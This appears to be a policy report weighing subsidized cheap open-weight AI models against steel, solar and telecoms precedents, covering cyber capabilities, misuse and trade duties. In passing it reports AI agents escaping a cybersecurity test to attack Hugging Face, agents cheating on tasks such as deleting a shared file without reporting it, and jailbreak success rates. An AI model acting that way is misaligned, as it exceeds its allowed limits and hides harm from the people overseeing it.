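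Closed models seem to lead open-weight models in cyber capabilities by several months. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry of Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If a subsidy shortened the delay in the example from five months to three, the safeguards would stop 48 attacks in the first year instead of 64. Closed developers also keep releasing stronger models, so their newest safeguards usually restrict a capability that no downloadable model has yet.

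Lower prices also let attackers make more attempts. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A criminal with $1,000 could have made 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's model was less capable and its price has since risen. Attackers who run their own copy of a model pay for computers instead of tokens, so a subsidized token price helps attackers mainly when they use the developer's own service, where the developer can still ban them. Even the smallest version of GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary laptop, at 217 gigabytes according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), but it fits on a rented server.

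### Reported misuse

Criminals have already used a Chinese model in serious attacks. In September and October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that open-source AI agents also played a part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but did not name the model behind them.

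These cases show that attackers find such models useful, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. Attackers use closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own servers and banned the accounts. DeepSeek could not have detected or cut off someone running a downloaded model.

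### What Chinese developers and regulators do about safety

Chinese developers do some safety work. Axios reported that Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and in the meantime gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But it had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and it admitted that it could not control the model once the weights were public. Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that the delay achieved little.

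KIberblick quotes GLM-5.3's model card, in which Z.ai discusses the unexpected growth of the model's cyber abilities and gives test scores. Just Security therefore goes too far in claiming that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. Still, Z.ai reported no safeguard tests of its own for GLM-5.2.

Several Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments. Z.ai signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, promising to define intolerable risks and explain how it would avoid them. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a similar domestic pledge. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models must not cross. None of these documents forces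 a company to withhold a dangerous model.

Chinese law is stricter, but it mostly addresses other dangers. Since August 2023, companies whose AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the Chinese public. A technical standard from 2024 covers 31 risks and requires at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The standard mainly covers political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, with little about cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model can pass every registration test and still help a foreign user hack a bank.

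Independent ratings place the leading Chinese developers near the weaker American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta a D. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a newer index that tests the models themselves. It gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model cannot get a top score by refusing everything. The testers run open-weight models without outside filters, as a motivated attacker would.

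### Evidence that cheap models are not always less safe

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) do not consistently follow a model's price or country.

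| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Switching to an open-weight model can improve safety, depending on which model users leave. A company that replaced GPT-6.2 Astra with the best of the open-weight models would see far more cheating, but one that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with the worst of them would probably see less. The error margins are wide, however. Cheating is also a different problem from misuse, because a model that works honestly for its user may do the same for a criminal.

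Openness and nationality are also easy to confuse. In Gray Swan's November competition, which invited people to break models' safeguards, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American company Nvidia, was the easiest of 24 models to break, with attackers succeeding in 11.4 per cent of attempts. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3 per cent. Terra is a mid-range OpenAI model, so strong safeguards don't require the highest price.

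In the best-known AI accident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation, so it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, and its weak safeguards, which also make it useful to attackers, allowed it to do this work.

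## What happened in steel and solar panels

Cheap Chinese AI models have competed with foreign ones for less than two years, too short a time to show what a long price war does to an industry. Steel and solar panels offer about two decades of evidence. In both industries, Chinese governments paid large subsidies, prices fell, foreign producers lost market share, and their governments imposed import duties. The world now has far more steel mills than it needs, whereas solar panels have become one of the cheapest ways to generate electricity.

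### Subsidized steel and excess capacity

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, measures steel subsidies by adding up each company's grants, tax concessions and cheap loans and dividing the total by its assets (OECD 2026). By this measure, the median Chinese steelmaker received 15 times as much as the median steelmaker elsewhere in 2024, and the Chinese rate had nearly doubled since 2019. The multiple is high partly because steelmakers elsewhere receive little. If the median steelmaker elsewhere received subsidies equal to 0.1 per cent of its assets, the Chinese median would be 1.5 per cent. The measure leaves out cheap land, energy and ore, so the true gap may be wider.

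Some local governments reward production directly. Yunhe County in Zhejiang province pays steelmakers up to 2.3 per cent of their annual sales, plus a bonus for each tonne above an agreed level. If a tonne costs $500 to make and sells for $490, a mill without help loses $10 a tonne and has good reason to cut production. At the full rate, the grant adds $11.27, so the mill earns $1.27 a tonne and keeps producing. The central government, by contrast, has told the industry to stop destructive price wars. The OECD still found 59 local support programmes for steel in 2025, only 22 of which disclosed how much money was available.

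In 2025 the world's mills could have made 640 million tonnes more steel than customers used. The OECD expects this excess capacity to reach 745 million tonnes by 2028, because companies plan to add up to 139 million tonnes of capacity while demand grows by only 34 million. More than half of this excess is in China. Chinese capacity has not grown much in recent years, but demand at home fell and the mills sold the surplus abroad. Chinese steel exports rose from 52 million tonnes in 2020 to 131 million in 2025, more than the European Union produced. Their value rose much less than their volume because prices fell. Subsidies therefore seem to have mattered more for keeping old mills open after demand fell than for building new ones.

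Subsidies also changed which companies grew. Normally, profitable companies with little debt tend to win customers. The OECD found that this link weakens as steelmakers receive more support, and that less subsidized companies lost market share despite having stronger finances. Across 15 industries, it estimates that subsidies explain about 22 per cent of the market share that growing companies gained between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60 per cent of the share gained by Chinese companies.

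### What other steelmakers cut

In the steel industry, investment in cleaner production is the closest parallel to AI developers' spending on safety. Steel from a low-emission plant costs more to make, but the buyer gets the same metal and most of the benefit goes to the public. A steelmaker short of money can therefore postpone building such a plant without losing customers.

In the first half of 2025, steelmakers put on hold projects that made up 19 per cent of the low-emission capacity expected by 2027, including plants that would have used hydrogen or captured their carbon. According to the OECD, this happened partly because excess capacity leaves steelmakers with less cash and makes borrowing more expensive. The OECD also blames high energy prices and uncertain regulation, and does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

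In June 2025 ArcelorMittal dropped plans for cleaner steel plants in Bremen and Eisenhüttenstadt, giving up €1.3 billion in public aid. It cited high energy prices and the weak steel market. Thyssenkrupp kept building a cleaner plant in Duisburg with about €2 billion of public money, while planning to cut or outsource 11,000 jobs. Low margins probably delayed some investment, but a company under severe pressure can keep a public-interest project going if someone else pays for much of it.

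China also subsidises cleaner steel. By early 2025, banks in Hebei province had lent 15.8 billion yuan to 11 steelmakers and one of their customers for low-carbon upgrades, at interest rates 0.05 to 1.5 percentage points below those on comparable loans. This saves the borrowers between 8 million and 237 million yuan a year in total. The programme does not require them to close any capacity, so each mill may become cleaner while the surplus persists. Abroad, about 86 per cent of Chinese investment in steelmaking goes to plants with large blast furnaces, which usually emit more than electric furnaces.

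Most steelmaking in rich countries has survived. Total capacity in OECD countries fell by only 0.4 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but by 7 per cent in Japan and almost 40 per cent in Britain.

### Steel tariffs and who paid for them

In March 2018 the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on steel from most countries under Section 232, a national security law. The economists Lydia Cox and Kadee Russ estimated in 2020 that steelmakers had gained about 1,000 jobs, while the steel and aluminium tariffs had left American manufacturing with about 75,000 fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing industries that also differed in other ways. But a loss is plausible, since industries that use steel employ roughly 80 times as many people as those that make it. The US International Trade Commission found a more modest effect in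 2023, estimating that in 2021 the tariffs raised American metal production by about $2.2 billion and lowered production in metal-using industries by about $3.5 billion.

The United States ended most exemptions from its steel tariff in 2025 and doubled the rate to 50 per cent in June, but kept it at 25 per cent for Britain. American steel output rose by 3.1 per cent that year. If employment in the industry, which has about 85,000 workers, had grown at the same rate, steelmakers would have added about 2,600 jobs. The tariffs account for only some of the extra output, because data centres and energy projects also increased demand. American customers paid much more for steel than buyers in most other markets. Mexico's steel production fell by about 6 per cent, partly because its mills lost access to American buyers, although Mexico was not the source of the surplus.

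Tariffs on raw steel also encourage companies to import finished goods that contain steel. In April 2026 the United States therefore began charging a steel tariff of 50 per cent of the full value on goods made almost entirely of steel, 25 per cent on many others with substantial steel content, and nothing on those with 15 per cent or less.

The EU has used quotas since 2018, with a 25 per cent duty on steel imported above them. In April 2026 EU negotiators agreed to cut the quotas by about 47 per cent from July and double the duty. Separately, since January 2026 the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has put a price on the carbon that foreign producers of steel and certain other goods emit. The charge depends on emissions, not on whether a government subsidized the mill, so it is the only one of these measures that directly rewards cleaner production.

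### How exporters get around duties

Governments had 395 anti-dumping and countervailing measures on steel in force or under investigation in 2025, including 113 aimed at China. These measures apply to particular products from particular countries, which makes them easier to avoid. Steel comes in about 3,500 grades, and an exporter can sometimes escape a duty by slightly changing a product's width, coating or chemistry. A Chinese exporter can also ship unfinished steel to another country for processing, so the finished product no longer counts as Chinese.

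The OECD examined more than 260 cases after its members acted against Chinese steel in 2023 and 2024. Imports from China fell as intended. In 88 cases, however, Chinese exports of the same product to Southeast Asia rose, and in 51 of those, Southeast Asian exports to OECD countries then rose too. This pattern suggests evasion in up to a fifth of the cases but doesn't prove it. For example, a Vietnamese mill might have exported its own steel while Vietnamese builders bought the Chinese steel. Even then, the duty would have achieved less than planned.

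Customs officers can find it hard to tell goods whose production has legally moved abroad from Chinese goods fraudulently relabelled as Vietnamese. One answer is a "melt and pour" rule, under which importers must declare where the steel was first made as well as where it was last processed. Canada used this approach in 2025, with a 25 per cent surtax on imports containing steel melted and poured in China. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, reports that an August 2026 White House study named more than 40 countries with an elevated risk of illegal transshipment.

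Narrow duties divert much of the surplus to other markets. The OECD found that Chinese steel shut out of one member's market often went to another with weaker enforcement. Broader tariffs and quotas leave fewer gaps, but they also penalize producers that have done nothing wrong.

### How China made solar panels cheap

Steel and solar panels are among the five most heavily subsidized of the 15 industries in the OECD's database, measured by subsidies as a share of company revenue from 2005 to 2024. Subsidies to solar panel makers fell in 2024 but rose as a share of revenue, because sales fell even faster.

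Chinese cities supplied much of the early support, and they started at different times. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) used the differences in timing to estimate what the subsidies achieved between 2004 and 2020. They compared cities that introduced a subsidy with a weighted mix of other cities whose solar industries had developed similarly beforehand. If a subsidized city then pulled ahead, the subsidy was the likely reason. Subsidies for production and innovation increased output and patents more than subsidies for installing panels did.

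A successful city may simply take business from its neighbours, so the gains of individual cities can overstate the national effect. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues accounted for this with a model of competition and shared knowledge between cities. They attribute 40 to 50 per cent of the national changes in solar innovation, prices and revenue to the city subsidies. They also estimate that the benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost of the subsidies by 65 per cent, before counting any environmental gains. Innovation subsidies gave the best value. State support for solar seems to have produced real technical progress.

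Solar panels were getting cheaper long before the Chinese subsidies. In 2024 dollars, their average price fell twentyfold before the subsidies began, from about $100 per watt in 1975 to $5 in the early 2000s. It fell another twentyfold to about 25 cents by 2025, mostly while the subsidies were in force. China now has more than 80 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity at every main stage of panel production.

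### What happened to Western panel makers

Many Western solar manufacturers failed. Solyndra, a Californian company with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt in 2011. Chinese subsidies were not the only cause, because Solyndra's unusual design had been expensive even before prices collapsed. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, went bankrupt in 2012. In China, the main subsidiary of Suntech, then one of the world's largest panel makers, became insolvent in 2013 despite subsidies.

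First Solar, the largest American survivor, makes panels from a thin film of another material instead of ordinary silicon. Its annual reports show that it spent between $130 million and $145 million a year on research from 2011 to 2015, through the worst of the price collapse. Research spending then fell by about two fifths, to about $85 million in 2018, and recovered to more than $150 million in 2023. One survivor cannot represent an industry in which most of its rivals closed and stopped doing research, but its record fits the mixed results of broader studies of import competition and research.

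Jain Family Institute's *A Tale of Two Solar Technologies* (2024) offers indirect evidence about technical progress by estimating how far costs fell for each doubling of experience. For thin-film panels, which were exempt from the 2018 American tariffs, the rate rose from 15 per cent in 2010–2018 to 38 per cent in 2019–2022. For ordinary silicon panels, it rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Most of the acceleration therefore happened in both technologies and probably had a common cause, though protection from Chinese competitors may also have helped First Solar improve its thin-film panels.

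### How investigators calculate duties

In 2011 SolarWorld, a German company with an American factory, asked the US government to act against Chinese solar panels. According to the energy institute RMI, SolarWorld and six unnamed companies alleged that Chinese government support let manufacturers sell the panels at unfairly low prices. The case led to US import duties.

An **anti-dumping duty** starts from the difference between a product's normal value and its export price:

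dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

The US Commerce Department treats China as a non-market economy, so it does not use Chinese home prices to decide what a fair export price would be. In 2012 it measured how much silicon, glass, labour and electricity the Chinese solar companies used, valued most of these at prices from Thailand, and added overheads and profit. This gave Trina Solar, a large Chinese maker, a dumping margin of 18.32 per cent. If Trina sold a panel for $100, the fair price by this method was about $118. Trina could therefore have covered its actual costs and still have been dumping under US law.

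A **countervailing duty** is based on the subsidy rate, which is the benefit a company gets from a subsidy divided by the sales that the subsidy supports. If a cheap state loan saves a company $5 million a year in interest and its sales are $500 million, the subsidy rate is 1 per cent. Officials calculated a combined rate of 15.97 per cent for all of Trina's subsidies.

An export subsidy lowers the export price, which increases the dumping margin. Adding the two rates would therefore have counted the subsidy twice, so officials subtracted it once.

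| Trina's duty in the October 2012 decision | Rate |
|---|---|
| Dumping margin | 18.32% |
| Less export subsidies | −10.54% |
| Anti-dumping duty | 7.78% |
| Countervailing duty | 15.97% |
| Total | 23.75% |

The export subsidies were mainly credits that China's export-import bank could offer to foreign buyers. Because the bank did not let American officials check its records, the officials assumed that Trina's customers had used the credits and applied a rate from an earlier case. About two thirds of Trina's measured subsidy therefore came from this assumption. Companies that did not show they were independent of the Chinese government faced a dumping margin of 249.96 per cent. A duty rate is a legal finding and can be a poor estimate of how much money a government gave.

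Before such duties become permanent, a separate body, the US International Trade Commission, must also find that the imports injured or threatened the American industry. The EU normally sets its anti-dumping duties no higher than needed to remove the injury.

### Europe's minimum price

The EU opened its own case against Chinese panels and settled most of it in August 2013. Participating Chinese companies agreed to charge at least 56 euro cents per watt and to keep their combined duty-free sales below about 7 gigawatts a year. The others paid duties that averaged 47.6 per cent. The EU later changed the minimum as prices fell.

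A minimum price protects local producers much as a duty does, but the exporter keeps the extra money, so the agreement risked making the supposedly subsidized companies more profitable. If the Chinese makers would otherwise have charged 46 cents per watt, the agreement gave them an extra 10 cents per watt, or €700 million a year on 7 gigawatts. European governments would have collected that sum from a 10-cent duty.

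The minimum price was also hard to enforce, because an exporter could officially charge 56 cents and return part of the money through a discount on something else. From 2015 the European Commission removed several companies from the agreement for breaking its terms. In 2016 it extended the duties to panels shipped through Taiwan and Malaysia, except those from genuine local producers. SolarWorld, the main company behind the complaint, still became insolvent in 2017. The EU let the measures expire in September 2018, partly to make solar power cheaper.

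### Relocation and the cost of the American solar duties

The American duties of 2012 applied only to panels whose cells came from China, so Chinese companies could avoid them by assembling panels in China with Taiwanese cells. *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) uses customs records to show that the duties brought in less than $10 million in their first two fiscal years. In 2014 the United States extended the duties to Taiwanese cells and to all panels assembled in China. Revenue rose to about $612 million in the 2016 fiscal year, then fell to $58 million the next year.

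By then Chinese companies had moved some production to Southeast Asia. They made 5 per cent of their panels outside China in 2012 and 20 per cent in 2019. Gerarden and colleagues estimate that China remained the cheapest place to make panels, excluding tariffs, so lower costs elsewhere cannot explain the move. Chinese companies that sold to the United States moved more production than those that did not. Trade data suggest that they shifted the last two stages of production instead of just relabelling finished panels.

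In 2018 the United States added a 30 per cent tariff on solar panels and cells from nearly every major exporter. The two manufacturers that asked for it, Suniva and SolarWorld, were both insolvent, according to an article from the think tank CFR. More companies began assembling panels in the United States, often with imported cells, because the first 2.5 gigawatts of imported cells each year were exempt. American production of cells did not increase. Panel prices rose by about 20 per cent relative to prices in other countries.

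Gerarden and colleagues built a model of the American panel market to estimate the total cost. They estimated that buyers purchase about 1.4 per cent fewer panels when the price rises by 1 per cent, inferred each manufacturer's costs in each location, and simulated the market without the tariffs.

| Effect of the tariffs on the United States, 2014–2020 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Panel buyers | −6.9 |
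| Makers with American factories | +1.6 |
| Tariff revenue | +4.2 |
| Less public money spent on subsidies for solar buyers | +10.1 |
| More local air pollution | −27.8 |
| Total | −18.8 |

The total depends heavily on pollution, since the other rows add up to a gain of $9 billion. The pollution estimate would have to be about three times too high for the tariffs to have helped the country. Gerarden and colleagues also put the worldwide climate damage at $120.5 billion. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody else installed the panels that Americans didn't buy.

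The tariffs created about 106,000 job-years in manufacturing but eliminated about 434,000 in installation, because every panel has to be installed, wherever it is made. Chinese companies weakened the tariffs by moving production, but this also limited the American loss, which would otherwise have been $23.8 billion. The model suggests that a subsidy of seven cents per watt for American panels would have increased employment in both manufacturing and installation, though with much smaller effects on national welfare.

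*The Incidence of the US-China Solar Trade War* (Wang and Houde, 2026) also finds that American manufacturers gained a little from the tariffs and installers lost a lot. In a 2021 draft, Houde and Wang estimated that each dollar of tariff raised the price of an installed system by $1.34, while Gerarden and colleagues find that wholesale panel prices rose by only 44 per cent of the 2014 tariffs and 67 per cent of the 2018 ones. The estimates may be compatible, because Wang and Houde study smaller systems and include the installers, who can add their own margin to a more expensive panel.

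### The dispute over excess capacity in 2026

Governments have kept adding trade measures. Husch Blackwell reports that on 6 August 2026 the White House issued a proclamation on imports of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, and products made from it. The proclamation followed an investigation under Section 232, the law behind the steel tariffs. A measure that covers both the material and the products is harder for exporters to avoid by moving the last stage of production to another country.

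China has tried to reduce its own steel and solar capacity. Between 2016 and 2018 it closed more than 150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity, but the surplus returned when demand fell. In 2025 officials began pressing solar companies to stop selling below cost, and leading polysilicon producers made plans to buy and close surplus plants. In January 2026 the competition regulator warned those producers not to agree on output or prices. China ended its tax rebate on solar exports in April 2026, which removed a subsidy to foreign buyers without the need for a foreign duty. Local governments still have reasons to protect their factories, and steelmakers plan up to 38.6 million tonnes of new capacity by 2028.

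The United States opened a much wider case in March 2026. On 25 November, the American trade office published its findings that unreasonable policies in 14 economies, including China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and Singapore, had led to excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The proposed tariffs are not yet in force, and comments are due by 5 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

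| Economy | Highest proposed tariff |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35%, or 20% with a trade agreement |
| India | 25%, or 17% with a trade agreement |
| China | 20% on most goods |
| Singapore | 20%, or 10% with a trade agreement |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% |

The trade office named nine kinds of Chinese policy as unreasonable, including industrial planning, extensive financial support and help for state-owned companies on non-commercial terms, according to Voice of America's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). Together with existing duties, the proposed tariffs could bring the total on some Chinese goods to more than 40 per cent. China's commerce ministry said the investigation violated WTO rules and called "overcapacity" a pretext for protectionism, Xinhua's *China firmly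 opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports.

Although the Chinese objection is self-interested, the American test is loose. In the notice that opened the case, USTR looked for large or persistent trade surpluses and unused capacity. A country can have a trade surplus because its people save a lot, and factories stand idle in any recession, so neither sign shows that a government caused the problem. Gundermann argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the tariffs will hurt efforts to solve global excess capacity. The tariffs would fall on the EU, Japan and South Korea, whose steelmakers suffer from the same Chinese surplus and whose help the United States would need.

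### What carries over to AI

The steel industry offers some evidence that price pressure reduces spending on the public good. Many steelmakers had weak profits and shrinking markets before they postponed projects of this kind. The comparison with AI safety work fits best for developers with thin margins, such as Z.ai and MiniMax, and worst for Anthropic, whose revenue is growing fast.

Steel subsidies probably did the most harm when demand fell and they kept loss-making mills open. If AI follows the same pattern, state support would matter more in a slump than it does now, when developers cannot get enough chips. The solar industry's history suggests that a subsidized industry can also become more efficient, in which case its low prices may outlast the subsidies.

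Duties would work differently on AI because a developer can copy a model at almost no cost. Each solar panel needs more silicon, glass and labour, so closing a factory reduces supply. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, thousands of people would still have its published weights. In AI, only the data centres that run the models could have excess capacity. Weights also cross borders without going through customs, and an American host can run a Chinese model on American computers. A user can switch to another host in minutes, whereas Chinese panel makers needed years and new factories to move production to Southeast Asia.

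Solar panels and AI models differ most in how they affect people who never bought them. Cheap solar panels gave those people cleaner air, which is why the American tariffs did so much damage. A cheap AI model with weak safeguards may help someone attack them, which strengthens the case for restricting it, but only if the restriction reaches the dangerous users. Suppose a model saves its users $7 billion a year and causes $10 billion of harm to others. A ban that removed it completely would bring a net gain of $3 billion. A ban that stopped only the most law-abiding fifth of its use would cost honest users about $1.4 billion, while attackers would keep using the copies they already had.

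## What happened in telecoms equipment

Telecoms equipment is a closer comparison with AI than steel or solar panels are, because a badly made telephone network can put everyone who depends on it at risk, including people who never chose the supplier. Security is the industry's nearest equivalent of AI safety, so we can look at what happened to it when a cheap Chinese supplier took over much of the market.

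### How Huawei and ZTE gained customers

Huawei and ZTE, both from Shenzhen, make the base stations, switches and software that phone companies use to build their networks. Huawei says its employees own it, while ZTE's largest shareholder is partly state-owned. Both companies first sold to Chinese towns and poorer countries that Western manufacturers had neglected, then moved into Europe, where BT chose Huawei as a major supplier in 2005. By the first half of 2019, Huawei had 28 per cent of the world market, Nokia had 16 per cent and Ericsson had 13 per cent, according to the research firm Dell'Oro.

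In the United States, the buyers were mostly small rural carriers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that Congress warned about the equipment in 2012, but that these carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked.

### How much the state helped

A December 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation by Yap put state support for Huawei at up to $75 billion and found that the company undercut its rivals' prices by about 30 per cent.

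| Kind of support | Estimate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, credit lines and other state finance | $46 billion | Face value, including credit offered to Huawei's customers |
| Tax savings | up to $25 billion | 2008 to 2018 |
| Cheap land | $2 billion | Purchases in Dongguan, 2014 to 2018 |
| Grants | $1.6 billion | Since 2008 |

The largest figure greatly overstates the subsidy because it counts loans, which borrowers have to repay. Chinese state banks charged Huawei's customers in developing countries about 3 per cent, roughly half the Chinese benchmark rate. If Huawei and its customers had borrowed the whole $46 billion for ten years at three percentage points below the benchmark, they would have saved $13.8 billion in interest. The true saving was probably smaller. Huawei said its customers had seldom used more than 10 per cent of a $30 billion credit line from the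 China Development Bank.

With that correction, total support falls from about $75 billion to $42 billion, or about 8 per cent of Huawei's revenue of roughly $550 billion from 2008 to 2018. A 30 per cent discount would cost much more. Huawei would charge $70 for equipment that a rival sells for $100, giving up $30, or 43 per cent of its own revenue. The support could have paid for about a fifth of such a discount, or almost a third if it all went to network equipment rather than phones.

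This calculation probably understates how much the help mattered, because some of it came when Huawei was small, and cheap credit can win an order whatever the price of the equipment. China's export-import bank offered to lend Pakistan $124.7 million for a surveillance system in Islamabad and waived most of the interest, on condition that Pakistan bought from Huawei. Pakistan's government agreed and dropped competitive bidding.

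Huawei replied that it had "never received any additional or special treatment", according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’*. It put its research subsidies at less than 0.3 per cent of revenue over a decade. On revenue of $550 billion, that would be up to $1.7 billion, which is close to the Journal's figure for grants, so Huawei and the Journal mainly disagree about taxes and loans. Huawei says other technology companies could claim the same tax breaks. Its rivals also had help, including about $10 billion in export credit support for Sweden's technology and telecoms companies.

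Lower engineering costs are the main competing explanation for the low prices. Huawei had about 80,000 research staff in 2018. If each cost $50,000 a year less than an engineer in Sweden or Finland, Huawei saved $4 billion that year, more than its average annual tax saving. The *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport, 2019) states that Huawei also spent more on research than Ericsson or Nokia, but usually a smaller share of its sales. It could spread the expense over more customers, partly because China kept foreign suppliers out of much of its home market. That protection was a valuable form of state support that the $75 billion does not include.

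### What happened to the rivals

The Canadian manufacturer Nortel was in trouble well before Huawei became a leading supplier in rich countries, though people often blame Huawei for its bankruptcy in January 2009. Nortel had expanded recklessly during the internet boom, lost about $27 billion in 2001 and dismissed its chief executive in 2004 over its accounts, which it then had to correct several times. Researchers at the University of Ottawa interviewed former executives and mostly blamed Nortel's management. Cheap competition probably made it harder for the company to recover. Hackers, apparently based in China, also had access to Nortel's files for years, but nobody has shown that Huawei received what they took.

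Other manufacturers merged. Nokia combined its network business with Siemens's, then bought Motorola's and finally Alcatel-Lucent, while Ericsson took over much of Nortel's wireless business. The British review attributes the mergers to high research costs, economies of scale and powerful customers who kept prices low.

The surviving companies kept spending on research. Ericsson raised its research spending from about 32 billion kronor in 2016 to 39 billion in 2018, according to its annual reports, despite losses in 2017 and 2018. Part of the rise came from changes in how it accounted for development costs. Nokia's spending fell from about €4.6 billion in 2018 to €4.1 billion in 2020, then recovered. Like those of AI developers, the companies' accounts do not show how much they spent on security.

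### Why the market neglected security

The British review concluded that the market gave companies too little reason to invest in security, for four reasons. Nobody had told the industry clearly what standard to meet. Companies did not bear the full cost of a security failure, because much of it fell on the government. Customers cared more about price and quality than about security. And security terms in contracts were hard to write, monitor and enforce.

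Price competition could make this worse. British phone companies were skilled at playing suppliers off against one another, and the review warned that a supplier under extreme pressure may cut costs in areas such as security, where buyers cannot easily see the difference.

The security of a telecoms network depended on how operators designed it as well as on which country made the equipment. In 2017 British officials said that Russia had attacked Britain's telecoms networks. The networks contained no Russian equipment, and the attackers exploited weaknesses in how operators had designed them.

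### What the inspectors found

Britain knew more about Huawei's software than most countries did. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearance could examine its code. Officials, phone companies and Huawei sit on the board that oversees the centre. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, 38 staff evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

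Many of the faults were elementary. Huawei's software for 4G base stations used OpenSSL, a free encryption library that programmers need to keep up to date. One version of the software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. A later release had only six complete copies, but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. The inspectors also found commands with "safe" in their names that skipped the safety check and called the unsafe command instead. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so disorderly that the inspectors could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had read.

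The board found "serious and systematic defects" and could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. The defects came from ordinary bad engineering, and any attacker could exploit them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think Chinese state interference had caused them.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software, but improvement was slow. The number of vulnerabilities had risen significantly in the next annual report, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. One was nationally significant, though Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it. A year later the board saw "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

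### Did low prices cause the weak security?

Huawei could easily have afforded better software. The promised $2 billion comes to $400 million a year, less than 3 per cent of its research budget in 2018. Raising its prices by about 0.4 per cent would have covered this and left a 30 per cent discount almost unchanged.

It had little commercial reason to do so. British officials first demanded better control of the software in 2010, and phone companies kept buying the equipment even though the centre sent them its findings. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies that use AI to behave the same way. He says they will "as always" ignore security and safety to save money. If he is right, demand for security would stay weak even if the cheap supplier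 left.

It is much harder to say whether Huawei's prices made its rivals careless. The British security agency thought Huawei's engineering more likely than other suppliers' to cause widespread failures, but no equivalent of the Banbury centre published findings on Ericsson or Nokia. Ericsson made elementary mistakes as well. In December 2018 an expired certificate in its software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2. To find out whether price pressure played a part, researchers would need to compare the quality of Ericsson's and Nokia's code before and after Huawei entered their markets. No one has published such a comparison, so there is no good evidence from telecoms that a subsidized supplier makes its competitors less safe.

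### Europe's abandoned subsidy case

The European Commission tried to deal with the subsidies directly. In May 2013 it decided in principle to investigate Chinese mobile network equipment for dumping and subsidies, but held off to allow time for talks. It acted on its own initiative because the European manufacturers had not complained. Ericsson, which sold equipment in China and had reason to fear retaliation, openly opposed the case. The Commission dropped the dumping part in March 2014 and settled the subsidy part that October, in return for promises that included closer monitoring of the market and talks on export credit.

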